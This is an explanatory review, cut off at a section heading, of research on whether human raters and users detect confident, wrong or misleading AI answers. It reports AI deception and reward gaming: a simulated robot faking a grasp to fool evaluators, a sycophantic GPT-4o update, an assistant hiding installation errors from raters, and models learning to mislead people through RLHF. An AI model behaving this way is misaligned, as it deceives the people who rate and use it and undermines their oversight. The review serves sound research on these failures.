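# Can human raters detect confident but wrong or misleading AI answers?

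## What is human feedback, and what would it take for it to track truth?

In the development of AI language models, human feedback means people's judgements about which of two answers is better, how good an answer is on a scale, or whether a claim in it is true. Developers use these judgements to test models and to train them, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people are likely to rate highly. RLHF does not itself check answers against the facts, so a false answer that looks right to raters earns the same reward as a true one. How much truthfulness a model can learn this way therefore depends on how often people notice false answers.

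The problem appeared early, in work on simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices instead of a programmed score. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair, typically in three to five seconds. One simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 such choices. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It fooled the evaluators by putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

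The evaluators saw only a flat picture, in which a real grasp and a fake one looked much the same. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answered at random. That assumption accounts for slips of attention, but not for a mistake that most people make in the same direction every time the trick appears.

### From comparisons to a trained model

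Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They called the result InstructGPT. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time. The developers use the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model: a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, higher for answers that people would prefer.
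3. The language model answers some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores go up. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

The third step uses the reward model's predictions in place of human labels. The model predicted the choices of the raters who supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with each other at a similar rate (about 73%), but two raters can agree on a false answer.

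Ratings are no longer the only training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

### Raters and users

Human feedback comes from two groups of people. Developers pay raters, also called annotators, to judge answers. User feedback comes from the people who asked the question, in forms such as a thumbs-up, a vote between two answers, or a reply complaining that something is wrong.

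Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters and asked them to infer what each user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. As the researchers acknowledge, the raters had not written the prompts, so they could misunderstand what a user meant. The raters also could not see where an answer would be used.

Users know exactly what they wanted, but they often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes a false one hard for them to notice. They also like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened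 the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, though some of the company's expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off.

User feedback still carries information that is hard to get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical replies from real conversations and had a language model sort them. The model classed 47.9% as useful to anyone asking the same question and the rest as personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1% as correct. When a model was shown the replies and asked to revise its answers, it resolved the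 complaint in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without the replies. For a smaller model, the replies raised the rate from 26% to 53%. An automatic judge scored the revisions, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real conversations, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

People who use the public site Chatbot Arena act something like raters when they type in a prompt and vote between two models' answers. Developers train on such votes and also advertise with them. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that this kind of feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on it.

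### Three ways an answer can fail

Suppose someone asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers 1859. Digging began that year, but the canal opened in 1869. This answer is confidently wrong, meaning that it is false and stated without any sign of doubt. A rater has to know the date or look it up to catch the error.

A model's own statement of confidence may be no help. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a deployed language model that runs on the user's own device. When asked how sure it was, the model reported an average confidence of about 99%. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance on both trivia questions and maths problems.

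Suppose a house buyer pastes in a surveyor's report and asks whether the house is in good condition. The model replies that the roof is two years old and that the wiring meets current standards. Both statements are true, but the report also describes sinking foundations. Misleading someone with statements that are each true, usually by leaving out what matters, is called paltering. A rater who checks the answer sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong. The rater also needs the omitted context, which here means reading the whole report.

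The last kind is the literal answer that misses the asker's intent. A laptop owner asks how to stop a disk warning from popping up, and the model accurately explains how to switch the warning off. But the disk is failing, and the owner wanted to fix the cause of the warning. A rater has to know the owner's purpose to see the problem, and the question may not reveal it. Another owner could ask the same question after copying everything to a new disk, and the same answer would be what they needed.

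Real answers don't always fit just one kind. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made some of their test answers by deleting one essential detail and smoothing over the gap. In one example, deleting the condition from a database command that removes inactive accounts makes it remove every account. This omission makes the answer simply wrong, and a rater who knows the database language could catch the error without further context.

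Developers ask for answers that avoid all three failures. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave raters for their final evaluations define a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead, and they count it as helpful to answer the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to express no more confidence than they have, not to create false impressions through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis, and to identify the need behind a request. In October 2026, OpenAI similarly asked models to go "beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Human feedback can teach these standards only if the people giving it can tell when an answer breaks them.

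### Correct, approved, and predicted to win approval

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that are easily confused: whether an answer is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it.

Establishing whether an answer is correct takes a lot of work. In their experiments, three to five people working without a time limit produced the answer key for a reading test, and a computer program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. A verdict that a study treats as correct is called a gold label. In practice, human judgement usually comes from one person in a hurry. The reward model imitates that person's judgement, so it reproduces their blind spots and adds errors of its own.

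Errors that belong only to the reward model are less worrying than errors it shares with people. If it gives high scores to answers that people would reject, someone who reads a few of them will probably notice. But if people also approve of the false answers, reading more samples may not help. Developers who spot-check their model are also human, as Wen and colleagues remark, so the same answers can mislead them.

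Two rates measure how well raters detect wrong or misleading answers. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters judge to be right. The detection rate is the share of wrong or misleading answers that they flag. When raters can only choose "right" or "wrong", the two rates add up to 100%. Only the detection rate makes much sense for paltering and for literal answers that miss intent, since the statements in such answers may all be true.

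In a hypothetical case, a model gives 200 answers, 140 right and 60 wrong, and raters approve 85% of the right ones.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong share of approved answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 55% | 119 | 27 | 27 of 146 (18%) |
| 70% | 30% | 119 | 42 | 42 of 161 (26%) |

The model is right 70% of the time in both rows, but raters approve 73% of its answers in the first row and about 80% in the second. A developer who saw only the approval figures would think the second model was better.

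The raters' overall accuracy can mislead as well. In the second row they reach the correct verdict on 137 of the 200 answers. Someone who approved everything without reading it would reach the correct verdict on 140 and detect no errors at all. (The opposite trick, rejecting everything, gives a perfect detection rate, so that number also needs the approval rate for right answers beside it.)

### When comparisons reveal the truth

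*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical answer to what feedback would need in order to work. It starts from an earlier result about raters who see everything relevant. These raters still make mistakes. They choose almost at random when two options are nearly equal, but the bigger the difference, the more reliably they pick the better one. Given unlimited comparisons, a developer can then infer how much better one option is from how often people choose it over another, which is enough to determine the best behaviour.

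The guarantee can fail when raters see only part of what happened. Standard training then rewards behaviour for how good it looks, given what raters assume about the part they can't see. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Raters who see a log without errors can't tell whether the assistant installed nothing or hid the error from a failed installation. If they assume there was no error, the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that whenever training on such feedback produces less than the best behaviour, the model is making its results look better than they are, sacrificing real performance to make a good impression, or both.

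A rater can read every word of an answer and still lack the information needed to judge it. The date the canal opened, the page about the foundations and the reason for the question about the disk all lie outside the answer. A rater who lacks them is in much the same position as the user looking at a clean log.

Giving raters more information is the obvious remedy, but in theory there are others. A developer who knows what raters can't see and what they assume about it can sometimes correct for this, although in other cases some ambiguity remains however much feedback raters give. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the model behaves could even give correct feedback without observing anything, though Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

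All of this assumes that raters' choices reflect what the developer wants to learn. If the developer wants to learn which answers are true, raters have to give weight to truth, and it isn't clear that they give it much. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific types of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while a separate group scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it by much less. This comparison doesn't show whether the people giving overall scores missed the factual errors or saw them and didn't mind much.

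The instructions raters receive also matter. InstructGPT's raters were told to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

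## How often do people accept a wrong answer as right?

The share of wrong answers that people accept varies widely across experiments. Programmers with 20 minutes, a search engine and a way to run code accepted 39% of wrong answers to programming questions, while members of the public accepted 87% of inaccurate answers to medical questions. Both experiments used older models. More recent experiments mostly found rates between these two.

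Some participants in these experiments acted as raters. Others acted more like users, with their own task to do and the freedom to accept or reject what a chatbot told them. None of the experiments used the trained contractors that developers hire.

### Judging answers from a recent model

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge answers from GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model when they collected the answers in August 2025. The participants worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and consulting, and most regularly did analytical work or made decisions in their jobs. The 15 questions came from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One question asks whether a short statement about free speech and democracy depends on a particular assumption. Participants read GPT-5's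 reasoning and conclusion, then said whether the response was correct.

Eight of the answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers left GPT-5's reasoning intact and planted an error in the final conclusion. A careful reader could therefore catch the error without looking anything up, because the conclusion didn't follow from the steps above it. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates:

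| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

With short answers, participants rejected right answers about as often as wrong ones, so their verdicts were almost no evidence of correctness. They did better with medium-length answers, but that difference may not be real. The study spread seven wrong answers over three lengths, so each figure is based on only a few questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 54% runs from 36% to 71%. The researchers also sorted different answers by length instead of writing the same answer at several lengths, so some of the questions may have been easier to judge. It is safer to conclude that people still missed a large share of the errors when they had clear instructions to judge correctness and were paid well.

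### Following wrong advice

Someone who consults a chatbot to get something done has less reason to look for mistakes. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that often prompt a quick, wrong answer. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

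Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 people in which participants followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that, across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

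These figures probably overstate how much the chatbot misled people, since many of them would have got the question wrong anyway. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts accuracy at about 46% without a chatbot, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. The 15-point drop is a better guide to the harm than the 80% who went along with bad advice. (People also chose when to consult the chatbot, and they may have done so mostly when they were stuck.)

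Consulting the chatbot made participants more confident, even when its answer was wrong. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to accept its wrong answers. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each right answer and gave them feedback after every question. This may have made participants somewhat more willing to overrule the chatbot, but its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

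Even people trying to learn from a chatbot can miss its errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning a science and technology subject online with a chatbot that made factual errors. The learners had an online textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems using a button on every chatbot response. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to a news release from Stevens Institute of Technology. They may have noticed more errors than they reported, but Li and colleagues also drew on surveys and interviews, and concluded that most participants struggled to detect the errors.

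Users can also fail to notice that a chatbot is agreeing with their mistakes throughout a conversation. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Only the correcting chatbot significantly improved their performance, but 71% of the participants didn't notice the other one's sycophancy, and on average they rated the two equally helpful and reliable.

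People do have some ability to detect a model's wrong answers, though. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated how likely a model's guess was to be correct, before and after interacting with the model. They moved towards the guess less when it was wrong. But the study found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

### Easy questions, hard questions

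People might at least be able to catch errors on questions that they find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this across an unusually wide range of tasks. They collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models, the newest of them versions of GPT-4 from 2023. The models had to:

- add two numbers of up to 100 digits each;
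- unscramble anagrams of 3 to 20 letters;
- name the most populous city within a given distance of another city;
- answer multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level;
- transform information, for instance by rescheduling a conference or alphabetising a patient's drugs.

To put these tasks on one scale, the researchers first surveyed people about how likely an average person would be to fail. For most tasks, they then looked for a measurable feature that tracked those expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. For the science questions, they used existing human difficulty ratings. Each score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, and one 16-letter anagram scores about 97.

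For a second survey, the researchers recruited mostly non-experts through the online platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Participants judged each model output by choosing "correct", "incorrect", "avoidant" or "unsure". An avoidant output doesn't answer the question, either because the model declines or because it produces something irrelevant.

Participants typically marked between 10% and 40% of wrong answers as correct, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. They could also say they were unsure, so they didn't necessarily recognize the other 60% to 90% as wrong.

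Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe range of difficulty, where the model rarely errs and people notice when it does. They found one only for easy additions and for a somewhat wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Even someone who couldn't solve an anagram can compare its letters with those of the proposed word. Checking an answer to a question like "What is the most populous city within 98 km of Altea?" takes a map and population figures. Without them, a person can only judge whether the answer sounds plausible.

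People didn't reject answers more often as questions got harder, even though they could tell which questions were difficult and models made more errors on those.

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, concluded that "humans are not able to supervise these models", according to Engadget. That claim is stronger than the results support. If people approve 10% to 40% of wrong answers, they still don't approve most of them, and participants with relevant knowledge might have done better. But where a single error could do serious harm, even 10% is too high.

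The same research helps explain why errors are harder to spot than they used to be. Early models often responded to hard questions with something that was obviously not an answer. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers where the older ones would have produced nothing usable. Zhou and colleagues have since collected anecdotal examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these don't show whether people would notice the errors.

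### Programmers and patients

The programmers mentioned at the start had better conditions for catching errors than most raters do. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked 517 answers that the free version of ChatGPT, at the time based on GPT-3.5, gave to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They then recruited 12 programmers, all but one of them students, and gave them up to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly.

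For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer from the forum, in random order and with the same formatting, and rated both for correctness. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant completed about five questions in 20 minutes, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers.

The 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' study failed to identify 39% of the wrong answers. All of them ran at least some of the code. They tended to miss errors when checking would have required setting up a program to run or reading long documentation. The study found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors in it, but with so few participants it could easily have missed one.

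Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. If a developer had trained a reward model on these preferences, that 77% would have counted in favour of wrong answers.

The medical result is more extreme, but its gold labels are weaker. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions from an online health forum and generated answers with GPT-3. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers then showed 96 online participants ten questions each, with answers from either GPT-3 or a doctor on the forum, and the participants didn't know which. They imagined being the patient and said whether each answer was valid, how far they trusted it and whether they would follow its advice.

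Participants called 95% of GPT-3's accurate answers valid, and 87% of the GPT-3 answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate. They called only 81% of the doctors' answers valid.

But some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than false, because three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group. The physicians may also have rated the AI's answers too harshly. In a follow-up, three of the original four also rated the doctors' answers. They knew which answers came from GPT-3 and scored those as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. The participants may therefore have been right to accept some of the answers labeled inaccurate.

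### Choosing the better answer

Most of these experiments asked raters whether an answer was right. For training data, raters usually compare answers instead, which can lead them to overlook errors. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small, openly available models to imitate ChatGPT. They then paid 71 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about $15 an hour to compare the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

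Tests with known answers gave very different results. On factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31%. The larger of the two models tested scored 20% before it learned to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards. Imitation made the model's answers look much more like ChatGPT's but made them less accurate on these questions.

The crowdworkers never judged the factual questions, so this gap doesn't show how often they detect errors. They were also choosing the better answer overall, so, as with Hosking and colleagues' quality scores, they may have missed the errors or noticed them and cared more about something else. Either way, a developer who relied on the comparisons would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Gudibande and colleagues left out prompts about code because they thought crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably.

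### Why the rates differ

The table below leaves out Gudibande and colleagues, whose comparisons give no false positive rate.

| Study | People and role | Task | Wrong answers that got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly non-experts, as raters | Sums, anagrams, geography, science, transforming information | Typically 10–40% marked correct |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers, as raters | Programming, with web search and code | 39% missed |
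| Friedman and colleagues | 24 professionals, as raters | Critical thinking | 46–75% accepted, depending on length |
| Shaw and Nave | 359 people, as users | Reasoning puzzles | 80% followed, when people consulted the chatbot |
| Li and colleagues | Learners, as users | Science and technology lessons, with textbook and web search | About 85% not reported |
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 members of the public, imagining they were patients | Medical questions | 87% called valid |

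These experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can suggest, but not prove, why the rates differ. How easily a person can check the answer seems to matter a great deal. People did well on anagrams, where they could verify an answer by looking at it, and programmers could at least run the code. The medical questions had no comparable check. But being able to check isn't enough. Friedman and colleagues' participants did not catch most of the planted errors, even though the errors contradicted the reasoning right above them.

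Access to a search engine doesn't guarantee that people will catch wrong answers either. The programmers and the learners both had one, but the programmers caught 61% of wrong answers and the learners reported about 15% of errors. The programmers' only task was to check answers. The learners were allowed to report errors and had a reason to, but they were also trying to learn the subject and probably knew too little to tell which statements needed checking.

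How often people accept wrong answers also depends on the options they are given. Raters who must choose "yes" or "no" have to guess when they don't know, and those who tend to trust the model will guess "yes". Zhou and colleagues let people answer "unsure", which may partly explain their lower false positive rate.

People in most of these tests saw far more errors than they would from a good model on ordinary questions. Seven of the 15 answers that Friedman and colleagues used were wrong, as were five of the eight ChatGPT answers that Kabir and colleagues used. Error rates this high still occur in some fields. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit from February 2025 in which about half of the answers from five popular chatbots were inaccurate or incomplete. But Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*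 (2026) suggests that chatbots may be making things up less often, while the remaining errors come in polished, confident language. People who get used to correct answers may stop checking, but testing this would take an experiment that changes only how often the model is wrong.

When wrong answers are rarer, a rejection is less likely to point to a real error, even if raters stay just as alert. Suppose raters reject 54% of wrong answers and 19% of right ones, as Friedman and colleagues' participants did with medium-length answers. If 500 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, raters reject 270 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so most rejected answers are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, they reject 27 wrong answers and about 180 right ones. Wrong answers would still get worse ratings on average, but nearly nine in ten rejected answers would be right.

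## Why do confident and polished answers get past raters?

Checking a claim takes time and often knowledge of the subject, but anyone can quickly see how sure an answer sounds, how long it is and whether it cites anything. Raters who can't check, or don't, may judge by these features instead. Psychologists call one version of this the confidence heuristic, in which people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. This is often sensible with people, since many of us sound less sure when we know less. It works with language models only if they also sound less sure when they are less likely to be right.

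### An assertive tone

After their experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues ran a second one to test whether tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, for a total of 1,500 outputs. Hidden instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions asked for complex, technical language or for words simple enough for a child, and some outputs had no style instruction.

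One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each output was. The researchers told the first group to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They also labeled 300 outputs themselves for each type of error to estimate how many errors there really were. The figures below exclude requests the model refused.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors flagged by the crowd | Factual errors found by the researchers | Most that the crowd could have caught |
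| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% | 57% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the crowd's figure divided by the researchers' figure. It is an upper limit on the detection rate, because some of the outputs the crowd flagged may not have contained errors. Even at that limit, crowdworkers missed about nine in ten of the outputs with errors when the tone was assertive.

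Crowd raters flagged cautious answers most often, although the researchers found the fewest errors there. Some raters may have been reacting to the hesitant tone. If so, the true detection rate for cautious answers was well below 57%. Complex language had little effect on how often the crowd flagged errors.

The researchers' labels are the weakest part of this experiment. They knew what they were testing and almost certainly noticed the tone of each answer, and they acknowledge their labels aren't strictly unbiased. They also labeled only about 60 outputs for each instruction, so 24.6% is around 14 outputs, and the differences between rows in their column could partly be due to chance. But they found far more errors than the crowd in every row except the cautious one, and it would take a lot of bias to produce gaps that large.

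The crowd's figures also combine several people's verdicts, usually by taking the most common one. If one person caught an error and three others did not, the total did not include the error.

Raters who are told to look things up may not do so. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both outputs and look for seven kinds of error.

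Assertive outputs also got higher quality scores. Quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations don't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may come across as more assertive. Raters were answering the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and an answer can be persuasive because it is good. The error flags are better evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the tone in that comparison.

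Raters' first impression of an answer may explain part of the effect. In their earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were off topic but no less accurate than the others, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then assumed that its facts were wrong too. Similarly, a confident tone could make raters think an answer is good and then assume that its facts are right.

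### Choosing between two deceptive answers

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The researchers call the second rating commitment. The models often rated their deceptive answers as unlikely to be true but still fairly easy to defend.

The researchers then showed student volunteers pairs of answers to the same prompt and asked, "Which response is more likely to influence your own thinking or decision?" An automatic monitor had classed both answers in each pair as deceptive. The students didn't see the commitment ratings.

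Fifteen students made 64 choices between two answers. In 13 cases the two answers had equal commitment, and in four others the student found both equally convincing. In the remaining 47, the student picked the answer with higher commitment 37 times, which the paper reports as 78% (95% confidence interval 64% to 89%).

This result doesn't establish that confident wording caused the preference. One answer in each pair came from a version of the model that the researchers had trained further on unethical choices, so the answers may have differed in many ways besides confidence. The commitment rating also depended on how coherent and persuasive the answer was. In a separate test with 231 answers, the rating correlated only weakly (0.32) with how confident the answers sounded to readers. The result also doesn't measure how often the students could detect deception, because both answers in each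 pair were deceptive.

### Hedges and plain statements

People can treat an answer as certain even if it doesn't include "I'm certain". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a trivia game with an imaginary AI assistant about the capitals of little-known countries, such as Palau. Players saw only the opening words of the assistant's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

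Players relied on Marvin's answers nearly 90% of the time, both when Marvin expressed certainty and when it used plain statements such as "The answer is". When Marvin expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Leaving out any sign of doubt was therefore enough to win their trust, and the models tested in 2023 rarely expressed doubt unless asked to.

Raters may be part of the reason. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four datasets of preferences between answers for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with such phrases 9% less often than plain ones. (A reward model trained on these datasets also gave its lowest scores to expressions of doubt.)

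Phrases of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), although the researchers had expected raters to favor emphatic certainty. The raters seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked confidence, and both effects were small.

Raters may have good reason to dislike hedged answers, which may be less useful and more likely to be wrong. When the researchers gave nine models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. We can't tell from the preference data whether raters rejected hedged texts for their wording or their content. The models' results suggest that confidence is some evidence that an answer is right, but someone who accepted every confident answer would have been wrong almost half the time.

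### Length and polish

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) directly compared the effects of factual errors, short length and bad grammar. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions were correct, some had factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes typical of an English learner. Each kind had one version of about 100 words and another of about 50.

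The researchers paid 377 Mechanical Turk workers to compare the answers in pairs and pick the better one or declare a tie. They also gave 200 of the comparisons to 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom they call experts. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a higher number means more wins. Five of the 12 versions are enough to show the pattern:

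| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct but with grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short, correct ones, so they would be expected to prefer the long, wrong answer about 58% of the time. Experts would be expected to prefer the short, correct answer about 69% of the time, though their ratings are less precise because they made far fewer comparisons.

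Halving an answer's length lowered its score from crowd raters by 72 to 121 points, depending on the version. Adding several major errors to a correct answer lowered its score by 66 points if it was long and 33 if it was short.

Some of these errors were obvious. One answer about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters could have been suspicious of that without looking anything up, so some of the crowdworkers were probably skimming. Wu and Aji had tried to prevent skimming by making people wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

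Raters can reasonably prefer longer answers, which often contain more useful detail. The crowdworkers could also have noticed the errors and decided that the detail mattered more, an ambiguity that also affected the overall quality scores and comparisons described earlier. But Wu and Aji also asked people to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowdworkers rated short answers with several major errors almost the same as short correct ones (955 against 963). If they had noticed the errors, they should have given the flawed answers lower accuracy ratings. The experts were much better at telling the two apart.

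The evidence on polish is weaker. Crowdworkers rated long answers with grammar mistakes slightly below long answers with major factual errors, but the difference was only 10 points. When Wu and Aji asked about language alone, both the crowd and the experts had trouble recognizing the spelling and grammar mistakes. (AI judges have biases of their own: GPT-4 favored longer answers even more than the crowd did, and *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that writing style sways AI judges of scientific ideas.)

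Longer explanations can also make people more confident that an answer is true, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The model said that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none.

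People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the model sounded surer or gave a longer explanation, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which isn't a meaningful difference.

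Steyvers and colleagues cite older psychology research, including work by Petty and Cacioppo in 1984, which suggests that people can find a longer argument more persuasive even when the extra length adds nothing of substance. However, Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

### Citations

Citations give readers a way to check an answer, but a reader who doesn't open them knows only that the answer has them.

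*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and picked the answer they preferred. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win, with estimated coefficients of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for number of citations. The link with length was less than half as strong when people wanted to look up a single fact.

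For about 800 of the conversations, a system built on a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, almost the same as the 0.273 for irrelevant citations, whose pages had no bearing on the claim.

People may have counted citations without opening them, but Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. They didn't vary the citations, and answers with many citations may also have covered more ground or been better in other ways. The voters were also users choosing the answer that suited them best, so the results don't show how often paid raters told to check sources would be misled by an irrelevant citation.

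### Can the wording reveal an error?

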